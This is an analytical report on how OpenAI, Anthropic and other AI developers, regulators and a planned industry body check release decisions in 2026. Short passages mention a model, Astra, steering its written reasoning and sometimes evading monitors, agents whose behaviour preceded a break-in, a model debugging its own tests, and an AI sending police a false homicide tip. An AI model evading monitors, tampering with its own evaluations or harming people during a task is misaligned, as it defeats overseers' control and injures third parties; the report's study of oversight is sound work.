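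Part of the complaint about overlapping boards is now out of date. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano had joined the nonprofit's board and the Safety and Security Committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment met the agreement's requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

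From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems act as their developers intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government on testing AI models. He therefore knows enough to question OpenAI's technical claims. Relevant expertise seemed to help on banks' voluntary risk committees.

He also seems to be a sincere dissenter, not someone OpenAI has assigned to criticise. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports that he has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Nemeth's experiments suggest that sincere dissent is more useful than criticism from a devil's advocate.

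The OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions, and credited the two attorneys general with helping to strengthen it. This addresses the criticism about expertise better than the one about staff, since Christiano is another part-time member and still holds a government post. In that post, he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

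OpenAI disputes a Financial Times report that it disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), and says the team still exists. *OpenAI Report Card* counts the team as dissolved, but the dispute may be partly about whether a team that has been split up or reorganised is still the same team.

### The rules for a model with Critical capability

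In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI said it had no models with Critical capability and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated the hacking abilities of its new model, Astra, as Critical. It released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra.

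OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet, so the April 2025 framework seems to remain in force. It predates the restructuring and does not mention the committee's power to halt the release of a model below the thresholds. It also lacks specific safeguards for a model with Critical capability, so OpenAI had to devise them as the launch approached instead of settling them in advance, as a clinical trial's charter does.

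OpenAI took substantial precautions. In August it paused some of Astra's training and testing until the work met stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger isolation, monitoring of everything the agents do, and tests that a model must pass before employees can use it. These measures address faults that the break-in exposed. The tests also create a checkpoint much earlier than release, although the overview does not specify who decides whether a model has passed.

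OpenAI also reported evidence that should have made the decision harder. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. But it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. AISI's simulations, which ran without some safeguards, had suggested the opposite.

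Someone had to decide how much weight to give each result, and the Safety and Security Committee exists to check this kind of judgment. The overview does not mention the committee. Its members may have examined the evidence thoroughly and approved the release, but outsiders cannot tell whether they asked for any changes.

OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each violation of this framework. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the first. OpenAI (2026) says the first framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

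OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes outside review optional, as critics say, but the older framework also requires it only when OpenAI thinks it is warranted and feasible. Critics also object that the new framework mostly covers models released to customers. It does cover some internal use where a model might evade oversight, which may include behaviour like the agents' in July.

The agreement with California should eventually make more of this public. OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring, but the company does not seem to have published it by early December. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose in the report when the committee delayed releases, what staff and money the committee has, and how the company informed it of the incidents that preceded the break-in.

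## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's safety framework, decide whether a model is safe enough to release. They have to explain their decisions in regular written reports, and a group of outsiders called the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors. But the framework does not give any committee the power to halt releases, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

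Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, dropping a promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the current one.

### How Anthropic writes a risk report

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every model it has released, and any internal model that might pose much greater risks than those in earlier reports. It goes through these steps:

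1. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or release models.
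4. They send their decision, the report and the employees' comments to the board and the trust.
5. Anthropic publishes the report. It can remove sensitive details, but it must disclose that each redaction exists.

Sending the employees' comments to the board and the trust is a useful safeguard. The experts know before they start that people outside management will read their colleagues' objections, and accountability works better when people expect it. But the board and the trust normally receive the report after the executives have approved it, so they don't make the decision themselves.

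The Responsible Scaling Officer has several jobs that conflict. The officer approves models, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints of violations. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder with a large financial stake in the company. NASA had a similar problem before the Columbia accident, when one official ran a safety review that covered his own work.

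The executives need explicit approval from both the board and the trust only when their case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors. For example, they might argue that a model is dangerous but adds little to the danger from rivals' models. In such cases, if the risk from the whole industry is high, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its rivals', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

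This rule applies the strictest check to the argument most open to motivated reasoning, since a company competing with others can nearly always point to a more careless rival. However, the executives can avoid the rule by concluding that the risk is low in absolute terms. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model as "low" when it released Claude Mythos 5.1, and there is no public sign that the board and the trust have ever had to approve a report.

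### When outsiders must review a report

Anthropic must get an outside review of a report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers could not tell whether they agree with its conclusions. The trust can also request a review of any report.

A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, AI research tools are plausibly a major cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally increase their effective computing power ninefold a year, threefold from more hardware and threefold from better methods, then at double the pace the yearly increase would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

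Anthropic decides whether its models have reached this threshold, and it revised the definition in July 2026. It decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed it by as much, because the threshold is meant to mark the point at which progress becomes self-reinforcing. The argument is reasonable, but the decision makes a compulsory review less likely. The revision took effect a week before 15 July, the date of the models that METR later reviewed. METR's estimate of a doubling for well-specified tasks is close to the threshold, although the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole.

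The policy has fairly strict rules for reviewers. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also cannot have a relative, partner or housemate at the company, which is a sensible rule in a field where many people know each other. Reviewers must also understand how safety tests can mislead, and should not depend entirely on AI developers for their revenue and reputation. METR meets the revenue requirement because donors fund it, but its reputation rests partly on access that developers grant. The trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

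Together, the reviewers see the whole report, except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them. They also judge whether the redactions were justified and whether the missing material matters to any disagreement.

Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Reviews will normally finish after the executives have decided, though the company hopes to complete them earlier in future. METR's review of the July models appeared almost four months after 15 July. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on the company, by late October METR had also questioned the methods behind a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low.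 METR seems to be the only organisation to have published such a review since the February rewrite.

A reviewer of a finished report sees only the evidence that Anthropic chose to put in it. Amodei acknowledged this in a September essay: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) takes this as an admission that a report can run to hundreds of pages and still be incomplete. Amodei's remedy was to let evaluators work inside Anthropic, and the company promised them permanent access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). METR staff have since started work there. But Anthropic made this promise voluntarily, like its earlier promise to pause, and could also withdraw it voluntarily.

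### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, receive none of its profits and are paid only for their time, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so they do not depend on the company's executives for reappointment. However, Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees.

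In late October 2026 the trust had four members and a vacancy. Neil Buddy Shah, an expert on global health, chaired it. The others were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's power to request outside reviews could partly make up for this, because it lets the trustees get a technical opinion that does not come from Anthropic's staff.

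The trust elects and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders control the election of the other three. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

For one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice and let Anthropic's employees decide by a vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. It can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. The trust therefore fully controls only three seats, the same number as the founders, and the employees could decide who fills the seventh. Mowshowitz likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

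It is hard to predict how employees would vote. Many own shares that would lose value if a cautious board delayed a model, and OpenAI's staff forced its board to reinstate Sam Altman in 2023. But Amodei says many people chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and they might support a director who defended those practices.

The trust did not have a working majority before the flotation either. One of its four seats on the board was empty in October, so its appointees held three of the six filled seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post based on the company's charter at the time, points out that the chief executive could break a tie. The trust could gain a majority by filling the vacancy.

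Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised more than $81 billion and was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The founders had never held extra voting power before. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic planned a special share to give them this power, partly to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders.

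The special share should make it harder for investors to punish the company for delaying a release. It also helps that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh its public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. But the founders run the company and own shares themselves, and protecting them from investor pressure doesn't reduce their own self-interest.

The trustees are among the most financially independent people in any of these arrangements, but they have little direct control over the decision to release a model. Unless the case for release depends heavily on competitors, the trust's only formal way to stop a release is to replace directors who will not act. The new directors would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule in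 the prospectus requiring executives to leave such decisions to the board. He also called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### Reporting violations inside the company

Anthropic's employees can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously or under their own names, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, employees must be able to send it to a board member. Anthropic must investigate, keep a record, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not confirm. According to Anthropic's revision log (2026), staff can now also ask informally whether something might be a violation.

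Anthropic also promises not to use contracts that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly, as OpenAI's old exit agreements did.

Employees have a better chance than most outsiders of noticing a misleading report because at least 200 of them receive the full text and can compare it with the public version. But complaints go to someone inside the company, which may deter staff from making them. Pilots reported many more of their mistakes once NASA, which had no power over them, began collecting the reports. The policy also does not require Anthropic to publish the number of complaints, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff trust the system.

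The February rewrite also left employees with less to report. Under the earlier versions, an employee could report that Anthropic was developing a model without the safeguards it had promised. Now executives can follow the policy and still approve a model that an employee considers too dangerous. About once a year, an outside firm will check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

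### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

The first policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The promise applied regardless of what its competitors did.

Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its most dangerous models are under control, but it will not commit to meeting that standard alone. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If only careful companies paused, careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the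 most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

Whether pausing would backfire depends on how competitors would react. Suppose Anthropic's work creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and two less careful rivals create 3% each, for a total of about 7%. If Anthropic paused and nothing else changed, the total would fall to about 6%. Pausing would make the world less safe only if it raised the risk from each rival above about 3.5%, for example because the rivals no longer felt any pressure to match Anthropic's safeguards. Nobody can measure in advance how much a pause would raise the risk from rivals, and Anthropic has a strong financial interest in believing the increase would be large.

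The old promise protected against that bias because Anthropic made it before knowing which model would be hard to make safe. A clinical trial's charter works the same way. Under the new policy, Anthropic will estimate its rivals' reactions when it has the most to lose from pausing.

Under the policy, Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also wait if it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk and that its own precautions are worse. Anthropic judges the evidence in both cases, and according to the policy, it will often not have enough. Since OpenAI and Google release models of similar ability, the first commitment will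 rarely apply.

Anthropic can still choose to pause, and in April it revised the policy to make this clearer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Amodei argues that a general halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that the company would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely. Amodei wants legislation to slow all developers together. This is consistent with the company's reasons for dropping its own promise, and a law would bind rivals as well. Until Congress passes one, Anthropic has neither a legal limit nor a firm limit of its own.

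Going public may have made it harder for Anthropic to pause voluntarily. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to automate its research. Shareholders who bought on that basis have good reason to object if the company slows this work.

### The charge of a broken promise

In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of actions, including dropping the promise to pause, that he thought contradicted Anthropic's reputation for caution. Calvin also objected that the company had written a second, weaker framework to comply with the law, and that this framework had no binding rules on internal use of models.

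In his reply, according to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility and accepted that the company had handled some other matters on the list badly. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying Mythos and blocking many requests related to biology. These decisions are evidence that the company sometimes puts safety before revenue. They are weaker evidence that it would keep its promise to pause, because a pause could cost far more than any of them.

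A harsher criticism appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers specifically cited the February change. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Nobel laureates and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

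The pledge did become weaker, but "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons. The number of signatures is also weak evidence about the policy. Some signatories want AI development to stop and others want it to go as fast as possible, so they would not agree on what a safe company should do. Anthropic does not seem to have published a direct reply to the statement.

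Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on how firm the promise was. The company says it always intended the policy to be a living document, and it openly replaced the commitment before it had to pause under it. Critics can fairly answer that a promise to pause has value only if the company cannot drop it once a pause becomes likely. Anthropic's staff, customers and regulators may have relied on the promise while it was in place.

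### Revisions that weakened or strengthened a check

| Date | Revision | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing at least every six months instead of every three | Weaker |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft of a model by sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
| February 2026 | No promise to pause regardless of competitors | Much weaker |
| February 2026 | Regular risk reports on all released models | Stronger |
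| April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| July 2026 | Full reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Slightly weaker |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Slightly stronger |

Anthropic adopted several of the weaker rules when the old ones were becoming inconvenient. It extended the testing interval after finishing a round of tests three days late. It narrowed the security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

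The company gave a plausible reason each time. Frequent deadlines had left its testers little time to improve their methods, and it thought the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk. A company honestly learning from experience would make some changes like these, but so would one finding good reasons for what it already wanted to do. The April revision is harder to explain by self-interest, because it gave outsiders a power the company could have kept.

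The board could take away the trust's new right to request reviews even if the trustees objected. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board only has to consult the trust before approving them. The trust's power to elect directors is better protected, because the charter in force in early October required the trust's consent before its special share could be converted into ordinary stock.

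## How AI developers' safeguards compare with those of other industries

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release but depends on the company for information. Anthropic's trustees, who have no stake in the company, can rarely stop a release directly. Risk assessors in older industries also have uneven powers. The table compares one assessor from each of these industries with those at five AI developers.

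| Risk assessor | Who appoints them | Who pays them | What they may see | What they may stop | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial's monitoring committee | Usually the sponsor | The sponsor | Results for each treatment group | Nothing; they advise the sponsor | Normally nothing during the trial |
| Naval Reactors site representatives | The program's headquarters | The government | All work at their site | Unsafe work | Very little |
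| Boeing's authorised representatives | Boeing, with FAA approval | Boeing | The design and its tests | Approval of a design that breaks the rules | Very little |
| Bank's chief risk officer | The chief executive or the board | The bank | Risks across the bank | Varies between banks | Very little |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Unclear | Any safety information it requests | Any release | No regular reports |
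| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | A fee for their time, with no shares | Full risk reports and employees' comments | Releases justified mainly by rivals' conduct | No regular reports, but it can request an outside review |
| Google DeepMind's safety staff | Google | Google | Internal test results | Unclear | What Google approves |
| Meta's safety staff | Meta | Meta | Internal test results | Unclear | What Meta approves |
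| xAI's safety staff, if any | SpaceX, its owner | SpaceX | Unclear | Nothing guaranteed by its published rules | Unclear |

On paper, OpenAI's committee has more power than a clinical trial's monitoring committee, which can only advise. The other industries differ most from AI in having regulators who can still act when the assessor fails. If a monitoring committee misses a danger, the drug company must still show its data to the FDA before selling the drug. Boeing needs the FAA to certify a new design, and supervisors can order a bank to raise capital. An American AI developer can normally release a model without any agency's approval.

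The government can sometimes stop a model after its release, when customers have already begun to use it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The department used an export-control directive and cited national security.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

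The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies for its index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. For governance and accountability, the experts gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

Google DeepMind has expanded its safety framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and use inside the company. But the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a release over executives' objections. The institute recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and commission an independent audit. DeepMind's founders had wanted more independence from Google and negotiated for years over a separate legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks.

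Meta has published a more detailed framework than before and rewards outsiders who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe, but it has no mechanism for auditing whether it follows the framework. According to the index, Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace the members of a board committee that blocked a release.

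The index found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The company has published danger thresholds, but no procedure links crossing them to release decisions. It was the only one of these five developers that did not answer the institute's survey, so its grade may reflect secrecy as well as poor safeguards, although outsiders have no good reason to give a secretive company the benefit of the doubt.

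The grades are averages of expert opinion, and some of the experts are prominent critics of the industry. The FDA would probably call that an intellectual conflict of interest. The specific findings are more useful because companies can refute them. Google, for example, could answer the main criticism of its governance by publicly stating which body can halt a release and what powers that body has.

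### What the law requires in late 2026

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Duties inside the company | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that signed it | Assign responsibility for managing severe risks and for checking that the process works | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | No compulsory audit |
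| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California's | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Accept liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Government evaluators inside companies |

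The European code is the most detailed on who should judge risk. Signatories must decide who is responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and those assessments must go to the board or an equivalent body. But the code lets companies decide how to organise this work and whether outsiders do it, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025).

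The code is firmer about testing models. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal because there are so few qualified evaluators. Companies can choose to sign the code as a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. When it appeared in July 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to comply with the Act.

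SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but doesn't require it to give them any power. The law's main benefit is that California can fine a company for ignoring its published framework. The risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise less, which critics accused OpenAI and Anthropic of doing in their second frameworks.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law's effect will depend heavily on who chooses the auditors. If developers choose and pay them, the law will repeat the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

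The draft SAFE AI Act would go much further. It would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and its evaluators would resemble the Navy's site representatives, who work inside a plant but do not report to its managers. According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, the draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it this month, those measures would not apply until mid-2028.

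Federal officials have claimed some authority without a new law. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House told developers that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm were "not optional". *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) contrasts this with the voluntary system that President Trump had approved a few weeks earlier.

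### The White House accord

That system is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
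- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

This is close to the three lines model plus an outside auditor. It would matter most at xAI, which appears to have the fewest safeguards in place. Some of the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

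The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They have until 31 January to adopt minimum standards for their controls. By then they also "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

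The auditors may start work before there are any standards to audit against, and the committees may meet before the auditors have found anything. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that nothing requires the auditors to finish by a particular date. An early deadline is still useful because it will soon show which companies have kept the simplest part of the promise.

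The voluntary accord on AI standards between Trump and AI leaders has no penalties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other". Competitors have a reason to expose each other's failures, but they all benefit from standards that are easy to meet. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg drafted the one-page accord. He described it as a start, and its text leaves open the possibility that Congress will later turn its steps into law.

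### A standards body run by the industry

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning an organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could fill in the missing details. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

In July, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test the most powerful AI models before release and be funded mostly by the industry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers.

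FINRA also gets its money from the firms it oversees, but it has legal backing. Most brokers that deal with the public must join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. It also reports that nobody has yet specified the new body's enforcement powers.

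The plans cover standards for outside testing, rules for reporting incidents and a system for certifying auditors. The certification system could do the most good or harm. If the body assigned an auditor to each company and paid auditors from a common fund, no developer could dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome finding. Both measures were among the reforms that worked in Gujarat. If the body only kept a list of approved auditors and let developers choose from it, each auditor would still have a reason to please its clients.

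Finding independent leaders is also difficult. The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's reporting. Both are well qualified, but METR might need certification from the body that Barnes would advise, and Christiano would help to set standards for a company that his foundation controls. The companies may not have approached all the candidates.

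Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel". An authority run by three companies could set rules that are cheap for them and expensive for smaller competitors. 李 adds that the first round of assessments is not expected to cover Meta and many developers of openly available models. The authority could therefore be too strict for some companies while missing others that pose similar risks.

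Other industries' experience suggests that industry bodies can work if members face penalties for poor performance. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. The utilities' shared insurer considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums, and a federal regulator can close a plant. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, started in the 1980s, had no comparable penalties in its early years. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing pollution more slowly than similar companies outside it. Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so it may not have caused the difference, but membership did not guarantee improvement.

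The proposed authority would be weak on two of the five features of independence, appointment and pay. The other three (access to evidence, power to stop a release and freedom to publish) are still undecided. Its founders could settle these before it opens, when no founder knows which company will receive the first bad report.

### Internal audit at an AI developer

Gomez and colleagues argue that AI developers should have internal audit, the third line in the three lines model. In 2025 they found little evidence that developers' audits or other checks covered the whole organisation rather than particular models or security systems. They propose auditing at three levels.

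| Level | What auditors would examine | How quickly the findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities are valid and safeguards work | Quickly | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, security and response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve, delay or overrule a decision, and how staff raise concerns | Slowest | Low |

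Most outside testers examine models, but the Hugging Face break-in shows why system and governance audits also matter. A system audit could have found that OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved, even if no one had predicted the attack. Governance auditors could have asked who had the authority to restart the tests after the server crashed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months earlier. An auditor with direct access to the board might have passed such concerns on, but only if employees trusted the auditor enough to raise them.

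Gomez and colleagues suggest that a chief audit executive inside the company could work with outside specialists. The executive would have access to the most sensitive material, and the specialists would see only what each task required. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it gives an employee control over the evidence the specialists see. Boeing's managers had a similar position between the company's representatives and the FAA's experts.

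Deciding how often to audit is harder. Major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of models would miss most of them. A yearly audit of decision-making powers might be enough, because those change less often. The companies could also audit their models before each release and their security systems every few months, but that may take more specialists than the field has.

Reporting to the board protects an auditor only if the board is independent of the chief executive. At Meta, it is hard to see how an auditor could prevail against Zuckerberg. The proposal is also based on reasoning and has not been tested. As with the three lines model in general, there seems to be no good evidence that it would lower the risk.

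### Where the comparison breaks down

Older industries learned how dangerous their products were partly from accidents, but AI developers have had few serious ones. As calculated earlier, ruling out a 5% chance of disaster per release takes 59 releases without one. At one release every 110 days, that would take almost 18 years, and the models would not stay comparable for that long. The computing power used in training has been growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate each new model would use about one and a half times as much as the last.

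Short release cycles also leave outsiders little time to review models, as METR's late review of Anthropic's July models showed. A regulator could require developers to wait for such reviews, but the FDA has never had to assess products that become obsolete within months.

Independent experts are scarcer in AI than in medicine. A company testing a heart drug can recruit from thousands of cardiologists who have never worked for it. Many of the people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked for a developer, depend on one for access or hope to be hired by one. Others have publicly argued that developers should stop building such models. Excluding everyone with either kind of conflict might leave nobody who understands the tests.

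Another difference is who gets hurt. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, and patients in a trial have agreed to take part, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no connection with the developer. Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm to the public. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the release is a bad bet for society. If courts could recover at most $50 billion from the company, its expected loss would be only $0.5 billion, and an assessor who served only the shareholders would approve the release even with perfect judgment.

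Removing bias is therefore not enough. Banks had the same problem, and regulators responded by making shareholders put up more capital. The liability rules in the draft SAFE AI Act have a similar purpose, but they cannot make a company pay more than it has.

AI developers also use their own models in risk analysis, as Anthropic did when Claude Opus 4.6 helped to debug the tests used to evaluate it. The other industries have no close parallel, since a product such as a drug cannot tamper with the results of its own trial. Even a model that does not tamper with results can make checks less independent than they look. If three independent reviewers each miss 10% of serious faults, all three will miss only 0.1% of them. If they all rely on one model that misses the same faults each time, all three could miss the same 10%.

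### Whether other industries also started with little data

Defenders of the comparison can reply that the other industries also had little data when they set up their safeguards. The first nuclear submarine, Nautilus, already had safeguards when it went to sea in 1955, although no ship had run on nuclear power before. The committee for the arrhythmia trial set its boundary for harm before the first patient enrolled, although its members expected the drugs to help.

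AI developers don't need to wait for accidents before giving outsiders more power. A company can decide without accident statistics who appoints its auditors and whether those auditors can publish, although it does need such statistics to choose a sensible deferral period for bonuses or to say how many clean tests are enough.

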